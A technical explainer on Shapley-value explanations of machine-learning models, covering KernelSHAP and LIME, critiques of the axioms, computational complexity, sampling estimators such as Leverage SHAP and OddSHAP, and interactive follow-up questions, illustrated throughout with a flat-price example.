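The squared errors add up to 100. Using only the order area, age, station gives shares of 60, 20 and 80, which also add up to 160, but their squared errors add up to 200. Unlike LIME's surrogate, this surrogate matches the model exactly for both the reference flat and the explained flat, because the regression requires it to.

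Lundberg and Lee derived the same regression for explaining predictions and noticed the parallel with the older result while preparing their paper. Van Batenburg considers their proof incomplete and supplies a full one. Lundberg and Lee's method, KernelSHAP, selects coalitions, fills in the absent features from a data set, queries the model, averages the outputs for each coalition and solves the weighted regression. The weight formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, which amounts to giving them infinite weight. In practice, the program sets the constant to v(∅) and calculates one coefficient from the others, so that the fit is exact for both coalitions. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) removes the constraint differently, by giving every feature an equal part of the gap, here 53.3, and fitting only the deviations from that part.

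If the program has queried every coalition, the regression gives the same numbers as the average over orders. When there are too many coalitions to query, the regression is more practical than averaging, because each query helps to estimate all the shares at once.

KernelSHAP and LIME both fit a weighted linear surrogate, so they differ mainly in their weights. The table compares the weights for ten features. The LIME column again divides the weight by three for each absent feature, and both columns are scaled so that a coalition lacking one feature has a weight of 1.

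| Features present | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the explained input) | infinite | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00015 |
| 0 (the reference) | infinite | 0.00005 |

Unlike LIME's weights, KernelSHAP's fall and then rise again as more of the original values are replaced, so an input with only one of those values counts as much as an input with nine. A KernelSHAP explanation is therefore local only in that it concerns one prediction, and it does not describe how the model behaves near the input. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are a heuristic choice, and that surrogates fitted with them can violate local accuracy or consistency. The flat's surrogate violated local accuracy, since its coefficients added up to 165 rather than the gap of 160. The objection is a good one if the person wants to account for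 the whole gap, but it has less force if they want to know how the price responds to small changes in the flat.

### Do the axioms suit explanation?

Kumar and colleagues question whether a rule for dividing money is suitable for explaining models. They object mainly to the linearity axiom, which game theorists have called "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. Without linearity, the remaining axioms (efficiency, symmetry and dummy) would also allow a rule that divides the gap equally among all features that have any effect. For the flat, that rule would give area, age and station 53.3 each, so only linearity prevents age from getting as much as station.

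The example also shows why linearity is useful. Kumar and colleagues concede that an attribution needs linearity to be informative about an additive model, where it recovers βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). Linearity also lets a program explain each tree of a random forest separately and then combine the results.

Kumar and colleagues find that Shapley values are as uninformative as the equal split for models that multiply their features. Suppose a model returns the product of two independent features that both have a mean of zero. For the values 0.5 and 20, the output is 10. If either feature is absent, the average output is zero, so whichever is added second gets the whole 10, and averaging over the two orders gives each a share of 5. The shares are equal whatever the two values are. The even split is defensible because the output differs from its average of zero only when both features are present. But the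 shares don't show that raising the first feature by 1 would add 20 to the output, while raising the second by 1 would add only 0.5.

A positive share is also an unreliable guide to action. Kumar and colleagues consider the score 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average score is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, and x gets a share of +2. That share might lead the person to increase x, which would lower the score because 2 is the maximum. Even with a well-chosen reference, a share doesn't measure the effect of changing one feature. Shrinking the flat to the reference's size would lower its price by 70, not by area's share of 65. A counterfactual explanation is a better guide because it gives a change that would produce the outcome the person wants.

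Another objection is that people don't explain things by averaging over every possible comparison. Kumar and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows unusually long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. If a beetle has both, people prefer to explain its wings by the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. When the reference is a beetle with neither mutation at another temperature, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so the mutations still get a third of the credit. But the temperature gets all the credit if the reference is a beetle with the same mutations at another temperature. The objection therefore applies mainly to explanations that use an average over the data as the reference, regardless of what the person wanted to compare.

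Lundberg and Lee had earlier tested whether people divide credit as Shapley values do. They told 52 people about three men who together earned one dollar for each question the best of them answered correctly. The men had 5, 4 and 0 correct answers, so they earned 5 dollars. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, because either of the first two men could have secured the first 4 dollars but only one could add the fifth. In another story, 30 people divided a sickness score between two symptoms. In both cases the most common answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the other methods tested, which included LIME for the symptoms and DeepLIFT for the earnings. Because the participants were asked to assign credit, the result supports Shapley values as an intuitively fair division, but doesn't show that the shares help anyone understand or use a model.

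### Features that settle the prediction but score zero

Researchers who define importance through logic make a more radical criticism. They look for the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show that exact Shapley values can conflict with this definition. In a single prediction, a relevant feature can have a share of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero share. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can have larger shares than relevant ones in true-or-false functions with any number of variables.

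Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a regression tree with two features as an example:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). Since x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 with no feature present, 1 with only x₁ and 1.25 with only x₂. Adding x₁ first raises the average by 0.25 and adding it second lowers it by 0.25, so its share is zero. The share of x₂ is 0.25.

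The two outputs for x₁ = 0 cause this result, though they play no part in guaranteeing the prediction. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) writes them as 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, which gives x₂ a share of α and leaves x₁ with zero. If α is 100, the outputs are −599 and 201, and x₂ gets a share of 100 in a prediction of 1. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a continuous regression model with the same fault, so it is not limited to artificial step functions.

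The calculation correctly explains why the output is 1 instead of the average of 0.75, but the critics are asking a different question. Whether x₁ = 1 raises or lowers the output depends on x₂. Its share is +0.5 compared with the input (0, 0) and −0.5 compared with (0, 1), and these effects cancel to give zero. A share of zero therefore doesn't mean that the feature could not have mattered. Naming a single reference reveals the opposite effects but still doesn't satisfy the critics' definition, because x₂ gets a share of 1 relative to (0, 0).

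The critics have changed their own diagnosis. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to the value function and keeps the Shapley formula. The new value function is

v(S) = 1 if the values of the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise

In the example, x₁ now gets a share of 1 and x₂ a share of 0. An irrelevant feature's share is always zero, because adding it to a coalition that lacks a guarantee never produces one. For regression, the user must specify how much the output can change before it counts as a different prediction.

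The new rule leaves out the size of output changes by design, which makes sense for class labels but loses much of what a person wants to know about a price. In the flat example, suppose each feature can take only the values of the two flats, and a price within 25 of 410 counts as unchanged. Area and station are then both needed to guarantee the price, and together they are enough, so each gets ½ and age gets nothing. If the tolerance is only 15, all three features are necessary and each gets a third. Neither result shows that age accounts for 20 of the 160. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on databases, suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value as possible fixes.

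Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from the two value functions on ten tables and a set of handwritten digits. Their program, nuSHAP, checks each guarantee only on a sample of inputs, and it used the same samples as the SHAP software. Agreement on the top five features, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.84 for a four-feature table of iris flowers, but 0.2 or less for several larger tables and close to 0 for the digits. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, but the iris result contradicts this. The low scores elsewhere count as errors by SHAP only under the logical definition of importance.

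### What one number per feature hides

Shapley values divide each interaction among the features involved, so the shares don't show whether the model contains any. A model without a product term, in which the larger area always added 65 and the station always added 75, would give the flat the same shares of 65, 20 and 75.

An interaction can reduce every share to 0. Take the earlier model that returns 1 if exactly one of two features is present, and an input with both features. Whichever feature is added first raises the output to 1, and the other lowers it back to 0, so each feature's contributions average to 0. As Fumagalli and colleagues describe, the Shapley values depend only on the differences v(S) − v(N without S) between each coalition and its complement, so adding the same amount to both values changes no share. In the "exactly one" model, every coalition has the same value as its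 complement, so these differences are all 0 and both shares are 0.

Interaction indices report joint effects separately. For two features i and j, the basic quantity is

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

which measures how much more the two features add together than they add separately. The Shapley interaction index averages this over coalitions S of the other features, with weights based on the orders of arrival. For area and station, it is 390 − 310 − 320 + 250 = 10 without age and 410 − 330 − 340 + 270 = 10 with it, so the index is 10. An explanation could then list 60 for area, 20 for age, 70 for the station and 10 for area and station together. In the "exactly one" model, each feature has an effect of 1 by itself and the pair has an interaction of −2, which makes the rule visible again.

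The drawback of including interactions is that the explanation gets long. Twenty features have 190 pairs, and over a million possible groups if larger interactions count too. Different indices also divide the joint effects of three or more features differently, so there is again more than one possible answer.

Other variants keep one number per feature but combine the numbers differently. *X-SHAP* (2020) adapts KernelSHAP to produce factors that multiply. A simpler way to get factors for the flat is to compute Shapley values for the logarithm of the price and exponentiate them. The larger area multiplies the reference price by about 1.22, the lower age by 1.06 and the station by 1.26, taking it from 250 to 410. People may find factors natural for prices, but using them doesn't remove the interaction. The house-price formula is neither a pure sum nor a pure product, so before averaging, the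 factors still depend on the order in which the features arrive.

She (2025), in *Beyond Additivity*, lets the data determine how the contributions combine. The method looks for an increasing function T and contributions βᵢ such that

T(v(S)) ≈ sum of T(βᵢ) over features in S

It also limits how many contributions may differ from zero. If T(x) = x¹⁰, contributions of 5 and 4 combine to about 5.05 instead of 9, which is close to taking the larger of the two. This kind of rule would credit the three men in the earlier story with about 5, 4 and 0 dollars. Those amounts are what each man could earn alone, but they add up to more than the 5 dollars the men received. She developed the method to measure how important features are to a model as a whole, so it doesn't directly replace the attribution of a single prediction.

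## How many queries a Shapley estimate needs

The Shapley formula uses the value of every coalition of features. Three features have 8 coalitions, 30 have about 1.07 billion, and 100 have about 1.27 × 10³⁰. With a fixed reference, each coalition takes one query, so at 1,000 queries per second, explaining one prediction would take 12 days with 30 features and about 4 × 10¹⁹ years with 100. Marginal sampling over 50 rows takes 50 queries per coalition, which would increase the time for 30 features to 20 months.

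A program with access only to the model's outputs must evaluate every coalition to guarantee an exact result. Every coalition has a weight in the formula, so a different value for a skipped one would change the shares. If the program can't evaluate them all, it has to estimate the shares from a sample of coalitions, unless it can use the model's internals.

### Which models allow an exact calculation

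Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that if the features are independent, computing Shapley values is about as hard as computing the model's average output. One direction follows because the Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average, so anyone who has them can work out the average. The average is easy to compute for linear regressions, decision trees, sums of trees and the log-odds of a logistic regression, which are linear. Computing it for the probability from a logistic regression is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. It is also #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid neurons, because each such neuron is a logistic regression.

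The choice of value function also matters. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the three main value functions for data whose features can depend on one another. In the table, "efficient" means that there is a method whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and "hard" means that no such method exists unless P = NP.

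| Model | Fixed reference | Marginal sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision tree, sum of trees | efficient | efficient | hard |
| Trees that vote on a class | hard | hard | hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid neurons | hard | hard | hard |

Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that conditional sampling is hard even for a model that only returns one of its features, because the difficulty then comes from the data.

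Shapley values are easier to compute for additive models, but the calculation can still be hard. Bassan and colleagues found that when features can take very many values, the calculation stays efficient for an additive regression whose curves are splines (smooth chains of polynomials), but becomes #P-hard if each curve is a neural network or a set of boosted trees. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that for binarized networks, a heavily simplified type, the calculation is efficient if width and sparsity are fixed but remains hard at constant depth.

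Approximating Shapley values can be hard too. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) studies formulas such as "(a and b) or (c and d)". Under widely held assumptions, no efficient method can approximate all their Shapley values with a small relative error, or even reliably tell which of two features has the larger value. This doesn't rule out the sampling methods below, which aim for a small absolute error, a much looser standard when a Shapley value is close to zero.

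### Sampling orders and coalitions

Permutation sampling averages each feature's contribution over a random sample of the orders in which features can be added, rather than over all of them. It queries the model once on the reference and once on the explained input, then d − 1 more times for each sampled order, where d is the number of features.

For the flat, area adds 60 in half the orders and 70 in the other half, so its Shapley value is 65 and any single order is wrong by 5. Averaging n random orders gives a typical error of 5/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. Reducing it to 0.5 takes 100 orders, even though there are only eight different inputs to query.

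In permutation sampling, each output helps estimate the shares of at most two features, the one just added and the one added next. KernelSHAP instead fits a regression in which each output helps estimate every feature's share. It draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to their regression weights. Practical versions avoid repeats by including all coalitions of a given size when the query budget allows.

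Leverage SHAP changes the sampling probabilities by first picking a coalition size, with every size equally likely, and then picking a random coalition of that size. With ten features, about 20 per cent of KernelSHAP's draws are single features and 7 per cent are coalitions of five, while Leverage SHAP draws each size about 11 per cent of the time. The name comes from leverage scores, which measure how much each row can influence a regression. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* proves that these scores depend only on coalition size here, so the program can use them without listing every coalition.

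The paper also gives a guarantee. Leverage SHAP needs a number of coalitions of the order of

d·log(d/δ) + d/(εδ)

for the following bound to hold with probability 1 − δ:

sum of squared errors in the shares ≤ ε·γ·(sum of squared shares)

The number γ measures how badly the best linear surrogate fits the coalition values. It is zero for a model without interactions and about 0.03 for the flat. The required number of coalitions therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of features, instead of doubling with each added feature. But the formula leaves out a constant factor, and calculating γ exactly requires all the coalition values, so a user can't use the guarantee to decide when to stop.

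In experiments with ten coalitions per feature, Leverage SHAP had a lower average error than KernelSHAP on all eight data sets. On the hardest data set, which covers crime in different communities, the squared errors added up to 11.8 per cent of the sum of squared shares for basic KernelSHAP, 2.3 per cent for the optimised version in the SHAP software and 1.4 per cent for Leverage SHAP. Because this measure squares the errors, 1.4 per cent corresponds to a typical error of about 12 per cent of the typical share.

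### Querying a coalition together with its complement

Most of the gap between basic and optimised KernelSHAP comes from paired sampling. Whenever the program queries a coalition, it also queries the complement, which contains all the other features. In the Leverage SHAP experiments, pairing reduced the squared error by a factor of roughly four or more.

To see why, split the value function into an odd part and an even part:

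odd(S) = (v(S) − v(N without S))/2

even(S) = (v(S) + v(N without S))/2

The even part has the same value for a coalition and its complement, so it has no effect on the Shapley values. Suppose adding feature i to a coalition S raises the even part by 7. Let T be the set of all features other than i that are not in S. Then T is the complement of S with i added, and T with i added is the complement of S, so adding i to T lowers the even part by 7. The Shapley formula gives S and T the same weight, so the two changes cancel.

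Paired sampling removes the even part from the regression. The shares must add up to the gap, so the sum of the surrogate's errors for a coalition and its complement is the same whatever the shares are. The fit can only improve the difference between the two errors, which depends on the odd part alone. Each pair therefore amounts to one equation:

(sum of shares in S) − (sum of shares outside S) = v(S) − v(N without S)

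For the flat, the model returns 250 for the reference and 410 for the full input, which gives the first equation below. Two more pairs of queries are enough to find all three shares.

| Coalition and complement | Equation |
|---|---|
| all; none | area + age + station = 410 − 250 = 160 |
| area; age and station | area − age − station = 310 − 340 = −30 |
| station; area and age | station − area − age = 320 − 330 = −10 |

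Adding the first two equations gives 2·area = 130, so area gets 65. Adding the first and third gives 2·station = 150, so station gets 75, which leaves 20 for age. These are the exact Shapley values, found with six queries instead of eight. An order and its reverse, such as area–age–station and station–age–area, would use the same six inputs and give the same result.

The result is exact because the model has no interaction of more than two features. If two features together add 10, their interaction raises the difference between a coalition and its complement by 10 when both are in the coalition, lowers it by 10 when neither is, and has no effect when they are on opposite sides. Giving each feature 5 separately has the same effect in all three cases. In such a model with d features, d suitable pairs of a coalition and its complement, or 2d queries with a fixed reference, determine all the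 shares. For 30 features that means 60 queries rather than a billion. The shares are also the averages of the two one-at-a-time results in the first section, which were 60 and 70 for area and 70 and 80 for the station.

A joint effect of three features breaks this pattern. Suppose the flat cost another 12 if it had the larger area, the lower age and the station together. The correct shares would be 69, 24 and 79, but the same six queries would give 71, 20 and 81. In the remaining pair of queries, age alone gives 270 and the other two features together give 390, a difference of −120, whereas the estimated shares imply 20 − 71 − 81 = −132. With this pair included, the regression recovers the correct shares.

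Mayer and Wüthrich proved in 2025 that paired KernelSHAP is exact for models with no interactions above order two. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) extended this to all models by showing that paired KernelSHAP gives the same shares as a paired regression that includes every two-feature interaction, provided there are enough samples to fit those interactions. Pairing therefore accounts for the interactions without estimating them. It isn't guaranteed to help, because m queries provide only m/2 equations, but in the OddSHAP experiments unpaired sampling did worse on every data set.

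### Fitting trees or polynomials first

Newer estimators fit a surrogate more flexible than a straight line and calculate the surrogate's Shapley values. PolySHAP fits a polynomial with interaction terms, then divides each interaction equally among its features, as in the earlier calculation for the flat.

Pairing already accounts for interactions between two features, so PolySHAP improves on paired KernelSHAP only if it includes interactions among three. There are 4,060 groups of three among 30 features and 161,700 among 100. Each group included adds a term to the regression, which needs more coalitions than terms. With many features, PolySHAP can therefore include only a small fraction of these groups, and its advantage shrinks.

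RegressionMSR, from Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, usually fits boosted trees, whose Shapley values a program can calculate exactly. The trees will not match the black box perfectly, so the method estimates a correction from the remaining errors. Linearity makes this possible:

shares of v = shares of the trees + shares of (v − trees)

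If the trees fit well, the remaining errors are small, so the correction varies little. To avoid bias, the method can divide the sample into parts and correct each set of trees using only coalitions that those trees were not trained on. Witter and colleagues report errors up to 11 times lower than permutation sampling's and up to 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. However, the trees need enough data, and KernelSHAP was more accurate with few queries.

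OddSHAP combines the two ideas. It queries pairs of coalitions, fits boosted trees to find the strongest interactions, and then runs a regression on the single features and those interactions. Each regression term is a function that equals 1 if a coalition contains an even number of the features in some group, and −1 otherwise. The function is odd if the group has an odd number of members, so OddSHAP can drop groups of two, four and so on. For the flat, the term for area has a coefficient of −32.5, and multiplying it by −2 gives the share of 65. The term for area and station together has a coefficient of 2.5, which the method can ignore without loss.

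OddSHAP uses about one interaction term for every ten coalitions. In tests with 10,000 coalitions, adding about 1,000 terms cut the squared error by a factor of 6 to 62 compared with using no interactions, but adding too many raised it again. With fewer than ten coalitions per feature, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the trees' Shapley values.

### A comparison at 100 coalitions per feature

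In the OddSHAP paper, Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven estimators on eight tasks with 14 to 101 features, using about 100 coalitions per feature. The table shows the average squared error for three of these tasks. In one, the model is DistilBERT, a small language model that judges 14-token excerpts from film reviews (tokens are words or parts of words). In the other two, the models are boosted trees trained on tabular data about tumours and crime. The columns have different scales, so only errors in the same column are comparable.

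| | DistilBERT, 14 features (× 10⁻⁶) | Cancer, 30 features (× 10⁻⁶) | Crime, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalitions evaluated | 1,440 | 2,281 | 11,126 |
| Permutation sampling | 620 | 110 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 77 | 32 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 31 | 300 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 46 | 4.2 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over the eight tasks. On the crime data, its squared error was about a twentieth of permutation sampling's, so permutation sampling would need roughly 20 times as many coalitions to match it. But no estimator was best on every task. RegressionMSR was more accurate than OddSHAP for both neural networks in the test, but less accurate than permutation sampling on the cancer data. FFD-RD, which assumes there are no interactions of five or more features, had an error of 0.64 × 10⁻⁶ on the cancer data but 1,600 × 10⁻⁶ for DistilBERT. This assumption suits tree models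 much better than deep networks. The best estimator therefore depends on how the black box combines its features, which the user may not know.

The comparison also favors estimators that fit trees, because the black boxes were themselves tree models. Fumagalli and colleagues used tree models because their exact Shapley values are available for checking the estimates. When Boetius and colleagues calculated exact values for neural networks, Leverage SHAP again beat KernelSHAP, while the tree-based version of RegressionMSR was good on some data sets and poor on others.

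These budgets are numbers of coalitions, not model calls. For the tables, each coalition value was an average over 50 rows, so explaining one prediction on the crime data took about 556,000 model calls. That is manageable with boosted trees but too expensive with a service that charges for every call.

### Error bars and stopping rules

Permutation sampling makes it easy to estimate the error. Each order gives a separate estimate of a feature's share. If these estimates have a standard deviation of s over n orders, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

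average ± 2·s/√n

After 25 orders, the interval for the flat's area would be about 65 ± 2. A program can keep drawing orders until every interval is narrow enough. If only the ranking matters, it can stop once the intervals of the leading features no longer overlap.

Such a rule can stop much too early. With two random orders, there is an even chance that both give area the same value, either 60 or 70. The standard deviation and the width of the interval are then zero, so the program would stop with an error of 5. Requiring a minimum number of orders reduces this risk. Checking after every order also makes it more likely that the interval will be narrow by luck at one of the checks, so it's safer to check only at a few points fixed in advance.

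A single run of a regression-based estimator doesn't show how much its shares would vary from run to run. The simplest remedy is to repeat the run with new coalitions, although this multiplies the number of queries. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the estimate is right. A method that fits trees and returns their Shapley values without a correction can be wrong by the same amount every time, and more queries may never remove the error. If every run fills in absent features from the same 50 rows, intervals computed from the runs don't account for the choice of rows.

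### What provable bounds need

Error bars estimate the likely size of the error, but a guarantee requires some limit on what the model could return for inputs the program has not queried. Sometimes the range of the output is enough. For example, a probability lies between 0 and 1, so no feature can change it by more than 1. Hoeffding's inequality then shows that about 74,000 random orders are enough to estimate one feature's share to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. With 30 features and a fixed reference, going through that many orders takes over two million queries. The number is so high because the guarantee must hold even for the worst possible model.

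Verified SHAP, the method of Boetius and colleagues, gives guaranteed bounds, but it needs access to the network's weights. It groups the coalitions by which features they include or exclude. For each group, it passes ranges of values through the network's layers to bound the output, then calculates bounds on the shares from these. It then splits the groups with the most uncertainty and repeats the calculation.

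In the house-price formula, the larger area adds 60 + 10·station, so its share must lie between 60 and 70. Coalitions without the station carry half the weight and give 60, and those with it carry the other half and give 70, so the share is 65. Eight queries would give the same number, but only the formula lets us rule out shares outside 60 to 70 before the program has tried every case.

The number of features does not predict Verified SHAP's running time well. For an image network with 64 patches as features, it found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds, although there are more than 10¹⁹ coalitions. This was possible because the network's output was constant over large groups of coalitions. On tabular data, it calculated exact values for up to 25 features. For a data set with 60 features, it narrowed the shares to within 10 per cent of the output in 13 seconds but did not reach 1 per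 cent within ten minutes. It failed to find tight bounds for three data sets with fewer than 60 features.

Knowing the model's form can help even more. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, consider models whose coalition values are products of one factor per feature, or weighted sums of such products. If feature j multiplies the value by uⱼ when it is present, the share of feature i is

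φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) × integral from t = 0 to 1 of the product of (1 − t + t·uⱼ) over all other features j

This replaces the sum over coalitions with a single integral, which a program can calculate exactly from about d/2 values of t. For a survival model with 396,065 features, an exact calculation took about five minutes, and one with a guaranteed error of at most 10⁻⁶ took 0.36 seconds. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to a given set of reference rows and does not cover the error from using a finite number of them. It also does not cover rounding errors.

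### Precision does not fix the choice of quantity

All these errors are distances from the Shapley values of one value function. More queries make an estimate more precise under whichever rule the program uses for absent features, but they don't reduce the differences between the values that different rules produce. In the earlier example of a city where flats near stations are small and old, the rules would still differ on whether adding a nearby station to an empty coalition raises or lowers its value.

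Exact shares can also mislead if the reference doesn't suit the question. With the larger reference flat of 100 square metres, six paired queries would again give exact shares of −65 for area, 20 for age and 85 for the station, which add up to the new gap of 40. They would still mislead a buyer who wanted to know why the flat costs more than a smaller one, because the negative share for area makes its size look like a reason for a lower price.

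## Answering a person's follow-up questions

A buyer who learns that a nearby station accounts for 75 thousand of the 160 thousand price difference between two flats may well ask whether the flat would still cost over 350 thousand without the station, or whether a station always adds that much. Weld and Bansal argue that explanation systems should support such follow-up questions, because one answer seldom covers everything a person wants to know. Drawing on Tim Miller's survey of psychological research, they add that people often don't name the alternative outcome they have in mind (the foil), so the first explanation may address the wrong one.

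A first explanation also has to leave a lot out, possibly including the detail this person needs. Weld and Bansal therefore compare explaining to a conversation in which the listener can keep asking questions until satisfied.

### What people ask next

In Weld and Bansal's list of follow-ups, a person may name a different foil, ask for more detail or narrow the question to one group, such as women over 50. The person may also edit the input, ask for the smallest change that would alter the output, or change which features the explanation uses. A program can answer all of these by querying the model again. Queries are not enough if the person wants to correct the model or see which training examples influenced a prediction.

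Weld and Bansal illustrate the idea with a possible dialogue about a network that tells dogs from fish. The network correctly labels a photograph as a fish, but LIME's explanation makes the user suspect that the network relies on the background. The user asks for the most influential training pictures. Some show sea anemones, but the pictures also suggest that the network recognises clownfish. The user then removes the background from the photograph and checks the new prediction and explanation. This tests the suspicion more directly than the earlier steps, although a fish without a background is an unusual input.

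Kuźba and Biecek (2020), in *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, used a chatbot to collect people's questions about a random forest that predicted a Titanic passenger's chance of surviving the sinking. People could type whatever they liked. The table shows how many of the 621 conversations contained each kind of question.

| Kind of question | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Why? | 73 |
| What if? | 72 |
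| Questions about the data | 54 |
| Which features matter? | 31 |
| How can I improve my chances? | 24 |
| Why do two predictions differ? | 1 |

What-if questions were as common as why-questions. In only one conversation did someone explicitly ask why two predictions differed, but people more often compared predictions implicitly, by asking about one passenger and then another. The median conversation had seven questions. Most of the users came from the data science community, so other people may ask different questions.

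Each kind of question calls for its own set of queries.

| Question | Procedure | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| What if the flat had no station nearby? | change one value | 1 |
| How does its price depend on its area? | what-if profile | one per area tried |
| How does the model treat flats near a station? | partial dependence | rows × values tried |
| Which features matter most across the city? | permutation importance | rows × (features + 1) |
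| What is enough to keep the price above 350? | anchor | depends on the answers |
| What would bring it below 350? | counterfactual search | depends on the answers |

The program can list all its queries in advance for the first four questions, but for the last two it chooses each query based on earlier answers.

### What-if questions and new contrasts

A what-if question translates directly into a query. Without a station, the model prices the flat at 330. If the program varies one feature over many values and leaves the others alone, it gets a what-if profile, which Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, write as

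g(z) = f(x with feature j set to z)

The profile for the flat's area is the straight line 130 + 3.5·area. It shows that one more square metre adds 3.5 thousand. The buyer could not have worked this out from area's share of 65.

A new foil may require a new attribution, but not always new queries. Suppose the buyer had in mind a flat like the reference but with a station nearby, which the model prices at 320. The gap is now 90, and the attribution gives 70 to area, 20 to age and nothing to the station. The program has already priced all four mixtures of these two flats, so it can answer without new queries. If a classifier returns a score for every class, the program can also use its stored scores to switch the foil to another class.

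### Questions about a group

Partial dependence averages the what-if profiles of many rows:

G(z) = (1/n) × sum over all rows xᵢ of f(xᵢ with feature j set to z)

In the earlier example of a city where flats near stations are small and old, the program sets the station feature to 1 for every flat and gets an average predicted price of 355. Setting it to 0 for every flat gives 280, so a station adds 75 on average. But the flats that really are near a station have an average prediction of 275, which is 75 lower than the 350 for the rest. Both comparisons answer the question of how the model treats flats near a station. The first, partial dependence, isolates the effect of the station input, while the second includes the effects of the flats' smaller size and greater age.

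Partial dependence is the same as marginal sampling with only one feature present, so it shares the weakness of querying unrealistic combinations. The average can also hide opposite effects. In the earlier "exactly one" model, if half the rows have the second feature, the partial dependence of the first feature is 0.5 whether it is present or absent. The individual profiles would show that adding the first feature raises the output by 1 in half the rows and lowers it by 1 in the others.

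Permutation importance depends on the model's error before and after shuffling a column, so it requires the true prices as well as the predictions. When a feature enters the model as a separate linear term with coefficient βⱼ, and the model's errors are unrelated to that feature, shuffling its column increases the mean squared error by about

2 × βⱼ² × variance of feature j

If the ages of flats have a standard deviation of 15 years, shuffling them adds 2 × 1 × 225 = 450. The result depends on which flats are included. If the buyer asks only about flats near a station, the station column contains only ones, so shuffling it has no effect and its importance is zero.

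Baniecki and colleagues show how one such question leads to another, using a model that estimates footballers' market value. The model valued Cristiano Ronaldo at 38 million euros. An attribution showed that his reactions and ball control raised the value most and that only his age lowered it. A what-if profile then showed that his estimated value would differ more than threefold between the youngest and oldest ages. But a histogram of the data, which required no queries to the model, showed that most players were younger than he was. The model's estimates for players like him might therefore be poor, which made part of the profile less trustworthy. Partial dependence showed a similar decline with age for players in general.

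They also tested whether a sequence of explanations helps people judge predictions. Thirty participants, mostly students with some machine learning experience, judged whether predictions of kidney injury for 12 hospital patients were right. Half of the predictions were wrong. The participants first saw one attribution, then a what-if profile as well, and finally a second attribution and a second profile.

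| | First screen | Second screen | Third screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 52.2% | 63.6% | 65.8% |
| Answers given with confidence | 23.1% | 29.4% | 35.3% |

Most of the improvement came with the first what-if profile. For one patient, the third screen lowered accuracy from 53 to 33 per cent. Participants judged the same patient three times and there was no comparison group, so some of the gain may come from having more time to think. They also saw a fixed sequence and could not choose their own follow-up questions.

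### What is enough?

An anchor is a set of feature values that nearly always keeps the prediction the same, whatever the other features are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced the method in *Anchors* because people could not tell which other inputs a LIME explanation applied to. LIME gave "not" a positive weight in a favourable review that contained "not bad", which could mislead someone about a review that contained "not good". The anchor for the first review consists of both "not" and "bad", so it clearly applies only to reviews that contain both words.

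A rule's precision is how often the model gives an altered input that satisfies the rule the same answer as the original input. Its coverage is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of at least 0.95 and preferred the rule with the greatest coverage among those that reached it.

If the buyer asks what is enough to keep the flat's price above 350, the program fixes the features in the rule and gives each remaining feature either the flat's value or the reference's, with equal probability.

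| Features fixed at the flat's values | Mixtures above 350 | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 of 8 | 25% | 100% |
| age | 1 of 4 | 25% | 50% |
| area | 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% |
| station | 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% |
| area, age | 1 of 2 | 50% | 25% |
| age, station | 1 of 2 | 50% | 25% |
| area, station | 2 of 2 | 100% | 25% |

Area and station together are enough, because the price is then 390 or 410, depending on the age.

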